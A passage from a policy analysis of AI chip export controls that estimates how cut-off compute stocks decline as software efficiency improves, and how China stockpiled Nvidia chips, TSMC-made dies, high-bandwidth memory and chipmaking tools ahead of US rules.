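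Revenue figures fit this account. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Lower prices and free models probably explain some of the difference, so the chip shortage is probably not the only cause.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives more weight to concentrating chips in a single project. It estimates that the United States has about five times China's computing power but that China is only three to six months behind, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It also estimates that OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put its whole 8% into one project, that project could match OpenAI. If China had only 2.8%, the project could not match OpenAI, assuming OpenAI kept its share. Concentration can make up for a small share for a while,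 but a government can't repeat the gain once all its chips are in one project.

The AI Futures Project also expects the gap between the United States and China to stay about the same size, partly because Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Epoch's finding that China's share is declining is better evidence because it is based on direct measurements of computing power. Spending is a poor proxy for computing power when Chinese buyers pay so much more for each unit.

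RAND expected the controls to have more effect as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, more than Huawei made in any quarter of 2025. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

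## When old chips remain enough

Three years into the cut-off, the holder in the running example has 0.7% of the world's computing power, but 86% of its original chips still work. The fall in its share helps a supplier that fears losing an AI race. It helps much less if the supplier fears a specific AI capability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. That danger can grow even as the stock of chips shrinks, because software keeps improving.

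### Races and fixed dangers

A model's rank against its rivals matters most where a stronger model can cancel out what a weaker one does. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives trading as an example. A firm whose model is slightly slower than its rival's misses the profitable trades, so an embargo that makes the firm fall behind hurts it even if all its chips still work.

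Cyber defence is partly like this, but biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. In that case, nobody is safer because the holder's models lag behind others, and the supplier has to ask whether the holder can obtain a model capable enough to help design such an agent.

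That level can be low for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about $10^{20}$ calculations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would do that many in three days. AlphaFold isn't a weapon, and Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. But a country could lose 99% of its chips and still have plenty to train models of AlphaFold's size.

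### How fast the requirement falls

A software efficiency gain is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. At a gain of 3× a year, if 900 chips can train a model in a month today, 300 will be able to train an equally capable one in a month next year, and 100 the year after.

Developers seldom run old and new training methods side by side at full scale, so researchers have to infer the gain from models released at different times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in two standard collections. It fits an equation that attributes part of the improvement to larger training runs and the rest to better methods. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given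 score about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3× a year ($2^{12/8}$). This figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and reason.

The estimate of 6× comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ and related it to the calculations $F$ used in training:

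$$C = k\ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much the score rises with more computing power, and $b$ is the quality of the software. The estimate of $k$ comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The weak point is the estimate of $k$, which is based on only twelve models. Using $k$ from the first two Llama generations gives a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while using $k$ from the third gives 20.

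The highest figures are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each of about a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and calculated how fast that record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was close to 60×.

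The full post shows how unstable this method is, with rates for individual capability levels running from about 2× to 30,000× a year. One trend starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of training. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same bracket with far less, though nobody had made training many times more efficient in that week. In the comments, a critic added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training partly because they use more computing power when they answer. The critic still expected the training requirement for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, which is fairly close to the post's overall estimate of 20×.

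| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: pre-training | 3× | 1.8× to 5.3×; 1.5× to 64× with later data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI: catching up | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around the overall estimate of 20× |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on some of these estimates, estimates 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. It also describes a serious problem with the 2024 method, which assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. One critic calculates that dropping this assumption could make estimated progress up to nine times slower. The evidence therefore supports a rate of several times a year, but not a much more precise figure.

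A holder cut off from new chips is usually a follower, so the catch-up rate fits it best, but only if it can learn from the leaders' models. The example uses the lower figure of 3× to be cautious.

### What the surviving chips can do

If software improves by a factor $g$ each year, the chips that survive after $t$ years can do as much as $(s\times g)^t$ times the original stock could at the start. The table uses the same 5% yearly loss as before.

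| Years after the cut-off | Chips still running | Equivalent at 1.5× a year | At 3× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 86% | 2.9 | 23 | 185 |
| 5 | 77% | 5.9 | 188 | 6,000 |

If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the chips that remain three years after the cut-off can do about 23 times as much as the whole original stock could on the day of the cut-off. A training run that would have taken the original stock 23 months would take the remaining chips one month. Capability rises much more slowly than computing power, so the resulting model wouldn't be 23 times better in any obvious sense, but it may have capabilities that were far out of reach at the cut-off.

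Chip wear does little to offset software gains. If wear removes 5% of computing capacity a year, any software gain above 5.3% a year still lets the holder do more than before. At Titan's worst-case loss of 13%, the gain has to exceed 15%. Every central estimate of yearly software gains is many times higher.

If everyone gets the same software, everyone's computing power becomes more useful by the same factor, so the holder still has 0.7% of the total and does not regain its former rank.

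### Who gets the new methods

The figure of 23 depends on the holder learning of every improvement. An embargo on chips doesn't stop anyone from reading published papers, but leading developers publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its paper on GPT-4 in 2023, which gave almost no information about the design, data or methods. Unpublished methods spread when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them, or another team has the same idea.

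In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate shared methods from private ones, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Shared progress made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3× a year. Some developers also had large private advantages. By the same measure, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

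Microsoft's advantage may come partly from computing done on other people's chips. Its small Phi models were trained on synthetic data, which developers often generate with a larger model. The usual count of training calculations leaves out the computing that went into that larger model. The same is true of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computing power. A holder of old chips could similarly train a small model on answers collected from a foreign model, as long as the foreign developer allows it.

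### Whether the gains reach small stocks

Some methods save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing improvements one at a time from small models and measuring how much more training each model then needed. The 2024 method of Ho and colleagues implies that software became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, even with improvements taken from other studies.

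They attribute most of the difference to the transformer, the model design that replaced the older LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at $10^{15}$ calculations to 26-fold at thirty times as many. If the trend continues to $10^{23}$ calculations, it explains most of the missing gain. That is a long extrapolation, because the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth as many calculations.

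A gain of 22,000 times over eleven years averages about 2.5× a year, and a gain of 100 times averages about 1.5×. A national stock with a tenth of the world's computing power is large enough to get the higher rate. A group with a few dozen chips might get only the lower one. After three years, its surviving chips would then do the work of about 3 times the original number, rather than 23 times.

But Mertens and colleagues found some of the fastest gains among small models. In their data, the smallest training run that a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, shrank 50-fold. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tested mostly changes in design and training, so their findings and those of Mertens and colleagues are compatible if small models improved mainly because of better data, much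 of it from larger models. In that case, a small group would depend heavily on what bigger developers release.

### Running a finished model

Many chip holders don't need to train models. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the largest published models take up around a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold such a model, as can thirteen 80-gigabyte A100s. Scher and colleagues propose limiting unmonitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents, which would therefore allow one copy.

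When a developer publishes a model's weights, a chip holder cut off from new supply gets a model trained on chips it could never have bought. The developer can't take the weights back. Supply controls still limit how many copies the holder can run. That limit matters a great deal for replacing office workers or searching for software flaws on a large scale, but much less if one copy can give one person dangerous advice.

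The number of copies also grows as software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better software cuts the price of running published models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science by about 3.2× a year. The estimate excludes the effect of cheaper hardware, and its interval is wide, from 1.5× to 6.8×. An old chip may therefore give about three times as many answers of the same quality each year as the year before. Its owner can also use that gain to let a model reason for longer, which often produces better answers without new training.

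This is also a problem for rules on running models. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that inspectors who identify powerful models by how much computing power they use will miss later models that are equally powerful but use less.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they would have to monitor even small clusters, because no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

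### Why the largest developers still get there first

Pilz and colleagues explain why controlling chips can still achieve something even if a given capability comes within reach of more people every year. Improvements in computing reduce the money needed to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. For example, training a model to label photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The same improvements also have a performance effect, which is that a given budget buys more performance, so when a student can afford to train a model that was once the best, the largest developers can train a better one.

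In one example, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each keep their spending constant. The large developer reaches a new capability first, the company later and the individual last. By then the large developer has more advanced capabilities. In practice the leaders also increase their spending and keep some methods private, so the gap can widen.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of computing power used in training. That amount grew by a factor of about 5,000 between the best model early in their data and the best at the end.

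A cut-off therefore delays a follower even when it can't stop it. If a leader uses $N$ times as much computing power for a training run as the holder can, the holder needs this many years to reach the same level:

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln(s\times g)}$$

Suppose a leader can use ten times as much computing power as the holder of the old chips on the day of the cut-off, and the leader's training runs then grow 2.3-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of computing power. The holder's delay in reaching a given capability depends on when the leader reaches it.

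| Software gain per year | Delay for a level reached on the day of the cut-off | Delay for a level reached three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

The delay more than doubles in three years because the leader's stock grows while the holder's shrinks. Obsolescence therefore helps against fixed dangers as long as nobody has reached them yet. For a capability that leading developers already have, a cut-off delays the holder by between several months and a couple of years, or not at all if one of those developers publishes its weights.

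Pilz and colleagues want governments to use such delays to prepare. Since a few large developers are likely to encounter a dangerous capability first, regulators can require them to test for it, share what they find and build defences before others catch up. This works less well once extra performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so followers have caught up with the leaders. If a model's ability to help a terrorist has a similar ceiling, the leaders' better models may offer little protection.

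### Thresholds that have to fall

A rule that keeps a fixed capability out of reach must cover smaller training runs every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier warning that computing power becomes "somewhat less governable" each year for this reason. Proposed treaties start from different limits. According to a table in *How to Catch a GPU*, Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations, while two other proposals would allow up to $10^{27}$.

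Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed do about $2\times10^{23}$ calculations a year, so they would need five years to reach the lower limit of $10^{24}$. But if better software cuts the calculations needed by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes $10^{24}$ calculations today would take a fifth as many in about 18 months, and the same sixteen chips could then train it in a year. If the factor were 20, they could do so after about six months of software improvement.

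*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. Lowering a threshold is easy, but someone then has to find and monitor the additional chips it covers. Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring has to cover more computing power over time, or a large amount from the start.

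Lowering the limit brings old chips under the rules just as they lose their commercial value. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 51 A100s. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, the limit would have to drop to 1.8 H100-equivalents after two years to keep out the same capability, and six A100s or 15 V100s would exceed it. Inspectors would then have to count V100s that commercial clouds have already retired. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem because the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms has stayed the same for decades.

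Barnett expects the approach to fail eventually if software keeps improving, for example to the point where one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months will probably also have to restrict some research.

### If everyone stops

An international agreement might stop both the growth of computing power and the development of better chips. Existing chips would then stop becoming obsolete, though they would still fail. If the rest of the world replaced failed chips to keep total computing power level, but the holder got no replacements, the holder's share would fall from 10% to about 8.6% after three years and 6% after ten. If total computing power instead grew 2.3-fold a year, the share would be about 0.001% after ten years.

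Under a halt, the holder's share halves in 13.5 years instead of nine months. Tritium's half-life is slightly shorter than that. The halt therefore removes nearly all of the rapid decline that makes chips look easier to control than plutonium. If chips kept failing as rarely as they did on the Delta cluster, the holder's share would still be more than 9% after a decade.

Software might keep improving in the meantime. If a halt reduced the gain from 3× to 1.1× a year, the holder's chips would still do about one and a half times as much after ten years as the full stock did at the start. At 3× a year, they would do about 35,000 times as much. A treaty that froze chips but did not restrict research would therefore delay a particular capability by a few years at most.

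A freeze on chips could also slow software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which capability is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality beyond the level of computing power adds nothing. With 10 units of computing power, capability cannot rise above 100, however much the algorithms improve. If the most important methods help only in ever larger training runs, as the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests, software progress after a freeze would be closer to stopping, as in this example, than to continuing at 3× a year.

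There are reasons to doubt it. The same paper notes that researchers may have focused on methods for large runs because their runs kept growing, so they might look for other improvements if growth stopped. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on computing power would dramatically slow the discovery of new methods. A halt that lets researchers keep using today's chips would not limit computing power that tightly.

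Restricting research is harder than restricting chips. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the leading models and interviewing them regularly. Governments would still have to trust that a rival had no secret programme, and the method would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

A treaty can't both stop chip progress and rely on it to make old stocks harmless. If members kept adding better chips under inspection, a stock outside the agreement would keep falling behind, but members would have far more computing power ready if the agreement collapsed. If they stopped adding chips, they would have to deal with existing stocks directly, as with plutonium. Chips would at least be easy to dispose of, since anyone can crush one and no later government can recover it. But an owner who could never buy another H100 would have a strong reason to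 keep the old ones.

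## How stockpiling delays the effect of a cut-off

Governments rarely cut off supply without warning. Officials consult allies and companies, newspapers report the talks, and the rule may give exporters several weeks to comply. A buyer who expects to lose access can use that time to buy as much as possible, and so have a larger stock when the cut-off begins.

### Why buyers order early

Ordering chips a year early is normally wasteful, because next year's chips will do more for the same money. Suppose a certain amount of computing power costs 100 today and will cost 70 next year, but smugglers would charge 250 for it after a ban. If the chance of a ban is $p$, a buyer who waits pays on average

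$$70(1-p)+250p$$

This exceeds 100 once $p$ is above one in six. The prices are invented, but they show why a rumour can set off a rush, because even an unlikely ban is worth stockpiling against if it would be expensive enough. Buyers who install the chips straight away also get an extra year's work from them, so an even smaller risk is enough to justify buying early.

Waiting to acquire plutonium would save nothing, and a stored kilogram keeps its value. A chip stored unused for three years doesn't wear out, but if the world's computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, the chip's share of the total falls to about a twelfth of what it was. Storing unused chips makes little sense, so a stockpile should consist mostly of chips that are already running.

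Manufacturers have a reason to hurry too. Fortune (2023) reported that by the autumn of 2023 Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for the year and was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before new rules took effect. Dealers who already own chips may instead hold them until the price rises. Li (2023) quotes a Chinese dealer who said in August 2023 that nobody wanted to sell and that prices had risen by 20% to 30% in about a week.

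### How much time a larger stock buys

Suppose buying ahead multiplies a holder's stock by $m$. After $t$ years without new supply, its share of the world's computing power is

$$m\times f\times\left(\frac{s}{G}\right)^t$$

The holder's advantage lasts until this share has fallen to $f$, the share it would have had on the day of the cut-off without buying ahead. That takes $d$ years, where $m(s/G)^d=1$, so

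$$d=\frac{\ln m}{\ln(G/s)}$$

From then on, the holder declines as it would have anyway, but $d$ years later. With $G=2.3$ and $s=0.95$, doubling the stock delays the decline by $0.69/0.88=0.78$ years, or about nine months.

| Stock multiplied by | World total grows 3.3× a year | 2.3× | 1.5× | Stays level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 7 months | 9 months | 18 months | 14 years |
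| 4 | 13 months | 19 months | 3 years | 27 years |
| 10 | 22 months | 31 months | 5 years | 45 years |

At 2.3-fold growth, the holder has to double its stock again for each further nine months of delay, so stockpiling quickly becomes expensive. Even ten times as many chips would delay the decline by less than three years.

Stockpiling delays the effect of a cut-off for longer when the world's stock of chips grows more slowly. If other countries only replace their failed chips, doubling the stockpile adds nearly 14 years. The longest times in that column are unrealistic because they assume that chips keep failing at only 5% a year for decades. But if production stopped everywhere, a country that had stockpiled would keep its larger share of the world's chips indefinitely. Negotiators of a worldwide halt should therefore expect states to buy heavily before it starts, and any limit based on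 each state's existing stock would reward those that did.

If the supplier wants to keep a fixed capability out of reach, stockpiling lets the holder reach it $\ln m/\ln(s\times g)$ years sooner, where $g$ is the yearly software efficiency gain. With software improving 3× a year, a holder who could use a tenth of a leader's computing power on the day of the cut-off would need 2.2 years without stockpiling to match what the leader could do that day. If it had doubled its stock before the cut-off, it would need 1.5 years, and if it had bought ten times as many chips, it wouldn't have to wait.

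A single large order can be enough to delay the effect of a cut-off. In 2023 Chinese companies ordered about 100,000 A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 for the Chinese market. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips could reach Scher and colleagues' training limit of $10^{24}$ calculations in under a day, and the looser limit of $10^{27}$ in two and a half years.

### Finished chips

In October 2022, US rules restricted chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to below the limit of 600 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800 (Fortune, 2023).

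Chinese companies soon expected Washington to ban these chips too. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba planned to spend $1 billion on chips for delivery that year, including the 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion on chips for 2024. If they had spent the full $4 billion on A800s at the same price of about $10,000 each, they would have bought 400,000, or about 126,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice China's new supply in the third quarter of 2023.

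Most of the second batch may never have arrived. The Commerce Department announced its new rules on 17 October 2023, to take effect in 30 days. But a week later Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied them immediately to its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips. Fortune reported that about $5 billion of orders were at risk. It isn't known how many chips Nvidia delivered before the government ended the notice period.

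The same thing happened with the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban in 2024, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The rush orders were worth more than $12 billion, and several billion dollars' worth had shipped by the time Washington required a licence in April.

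Reports differ on how many chips arrived. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured Nvidia H20 shipments worth billions* (2025) leaves open whether Nvidia delivered the full million, while Asia Times reports that at least a million reached China. Both may be right if the Asia Times figure includes chips from before the rush. At $12,000 each, "several billion dollars" would buy perhaps 250,000 to 500,000 H20s.

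Even the full million H20s would have gained China little time. They have the computing power of about 150,000 H100s, and the world had about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025. If China had a tenth of these, a million H20s would have increased its stock by 22%. Because the world's total tripled that year, this would have improved China's relative position by about two months. If only 250,000 to 500,000 arrived, the gain was between two and five weeks. The H20's fast memory makes it more useful than its computing power suggests, but it would have to be several times more useful to gain China half a year.

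The analysts in Asia Times expected the H20 stockpile to run out in about a year. By then, companies would have installed all the chips and could not expand by adding more, but the H20s already installed would continue to serve customers.

### Processor dies

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a processor's circuits. A factory packages it with memory to make a finished chip. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one large processor die, and its successor, the 910C, uses two. US rules barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, but it made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company in these purchases and estimates they were worth roughly $500 million.

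The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. But Huawei already had most of what it needed for the next two years.

TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 2 million dies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that Huawei acquired more than 2.9 million, which would mean it paid about $170 a die.

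Each 910C uses two dies, so two million dies would make a million 910Cs if none failed during assembly. CSIS expected about 750,000, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. That implies a quarter would be lost. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed on paper, so 750,000 of them would equal about 600,000 H100s. With the same losses, the larger estimate of 2.9 million dies would give about 870,000 H100-equivalents.

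A stored die becomes obsolete as fast as a finished chip, since its circuits can't be improved. A 2024 die that Huawei packaged two years later would still be a 2024 processor, in a world with several times as much computing power. This gave Huawei a reason to use the dies quickly, and it did. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contained about two million processor dies, not counting any lost in assembly. Some of the dies came from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

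In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's TSMC dies to run out within nine months. A press report quoted by IEEE ComSoc says that Huawei's output projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in inventory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the remaining dies during 2026. SMIC should have enough capacity to replace them by then, so Huawei's stock of TSMC dies should be enough to cover the gap.

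### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, keeps its value somewhat longer than a processor die because memory speed has improved more slowly than calculation speed. A company can also use stored stacks in a newer chip if the chip's design supports them.

For two years after the first US chip rules, Chinese firms could still buy massive volumes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. They began stockpiling it early in 2024 because they expected a ban, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, Asia Times reported, citing Reuters. Samsung had memory to sell because it had won little business from Western chip designers.

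On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in those four weeks. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that they were probably worth over $1 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so seven million were enough for 875,000 chips, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. In all, China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

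The figure of seven million warrants some caution. AI Frontiers reports the same number, and Epoch AI also uses a total of 13 million, but neither describes a separate count. However, CSIS's more general finding that Huawei had enough memory for over a year of production suggests a stockpile of similar size.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026, assuming that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging.

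| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| China's purchases before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's 80% | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | 1.5 |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

After packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory may have let Huawei save some of its stockpile in 2025. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the whole stockpile in 2026.

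The remaining stacks are also becoming harder to use. Most are 16-gigabyte stacks from an older generation called HBM2E. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs faster, 24-gigabyte stacks, so Huawei can use the stored ones only to make more 910Cs.

Prices suggest that memory is running short. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report carried by Mint in September 2026, says that the price of Huawei's 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000. Huawei had also raised the 950DT's price by 20% to 50% in two months. Chinese companies were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price elsewhere. A worldwide memory shortage explains part of the increase, but a company with plenty of stored memory would have less need to pay such prices.

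*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. Some of Huawei's HBM may come from smugglers or from domestic production that is larger than it looks. The estimate of how much of the stockpile remains therefore depends on assumptions about smuggling and domestic production.

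### Chipmaking tools and spare parts

A stockpile of chipmaking tools keeps its value longest because the tools produce new chips every year. If a holder loses 5% of its chips each year while the world total grows 2.3-fold each year, doubling its stock of chips before the cut-off delays the fall in its share of the world total by nine months, however long the cut-off lasts. If the holder instead buys tools that can make half its original stock every year, the delay is six months after one year, 13 months after three and 19 months after five.

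Even with those tools, the holder falls behind. If it began with 10% of the world's computing power, after five years it would have 0.5% with the tools and 0.1% without them. But the tools let it improve the designs of the chips it makes, which it can't do with finished chips or dies.

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking tools at $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Two years earlier it had bought almost none. Some of the tools were for factories Huawei was already building, and others were for engineers to take apart and copy, so the total includes more than stockpiling.

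CXMT, China's main producer of computer memory, is a clearer case. It stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List, which would have required its American suppliers to obtain licences. It was never listed, so it could keep buying tools even after it had built up a reserve. The December package added more than 140 Chinese companies to the list but left out CXMT, according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*.

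Differences between allies' rules give buyers much more time to stockpile than a notice period does. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its rules on tools because their governments have their own export controls. Patel and colleagues say that matching controls often come six months later or never. In the meantime, Chinese companies can order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers, which charge extra for fast delivery. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* also expected further Japanese and Dutch controls only after the American rules of December 2024.

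Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They think SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. It is unclear how much of this capacity depends on tools that SMIC bought ahead of a rule. SMIC can also still buy some older ASML machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, the class that includes the Ascends.

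Chinese firms may now also be stockpiling hybrid bonders, machines that join one die on top of another. US controls don't cover these machines, and Huawei hopes to use the technique in its Ascend chips from 2030. Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonder, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The rise could reflect ordinary expansion or buying ahead of expected controls.

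Spare parts determine how long stored tools remain useful. A factory can stockpile valves, pumps and other parts that wear out, but it can't stockpile visits from the manufacturer's engineers or future software updates. An owner can also take parts from one machine to repair another, though this reduces output.

### Rules without notice

The simplest response is to make a rule effective on the day it is announced. Patel and colleagues' estimates imply that if the memory controls had taken effect on 2 December 2024, China would have had about six million stacks instead of 13 million, so more than half of the stockpile came from the notice period. Before packaging losses, six million stacks would have been enough for 750,000 910Cs, and 13 million were enough for 1.6 million.

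The October 2023 rules show that a government can cancel a notice period after announcing it. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Samsung apparently had memory ready to ship while Nvidia's customers were waiting for chips. A supplier that wants to stop a rush should still worry most about goods already in warehouses.

Export controls imposed without warning are costly for exporters. The first US restrictions on Nvidia's sales, in August 2022, put $400 million of the company's expected quarterly revenue from China at risk, according to Fortune. Companies may also be left with products designed for a market they can no longer enter. Advance notice lets companies point out mistakes in a rule and gives allies time to adopt the same controls. Without those allied controls, a buyer cut off by a sudden American ban may simply switch to a Japanese supplier.

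A surprise cut-off does not prevent stockpiling altogether. Chinese companies started buying memory in early 2024, months before any announcement, because officials and the press had long discussed a ban. They prepared for an H20 ban in the same way. If the US government often acts without notice, foreign customers have a reason to keep larger reserves at all times.

As a compromise, governments could give companies notice of a cut-off but limit shipments during the notice period to the usual monthly rate. Exporters could still fulfil ordinary contracts, but buyers couldn't fit a year's orders into a month. Officials would need reliable sales records to set the limit, and companies with growing sales would object that it was too low.

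### Controls on components and servicing

A stockpile of one component is of little use without the others. China had 13 million high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for 1.45 million. A control on either component before the rush to stockpile would therefore have limited the number of finished chips. The United States restricted AI chips in October 2022 but did not impose country-wide controls on HBM until December 2024, and Huawei used those 26 months to collect both components.

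Component controls impose costs on allies. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate HBM production alongside the American company Micron, so Korean firms lose sales when the United States cuts off China's supply. China can also retaliate, as it did by restricting exports of rare earth minerals and magnets.

Buyers also look for ways around the controls. After the memory rule took effect, the suppliers CoAsia Electronics and Faraday sent China non-functional chips with HBM attached, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei also found a partial substitute, a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can produce in large quantities. About half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 appear to use it. Those chips have half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells them mainly for processing users' requests before another chip generates the answer.

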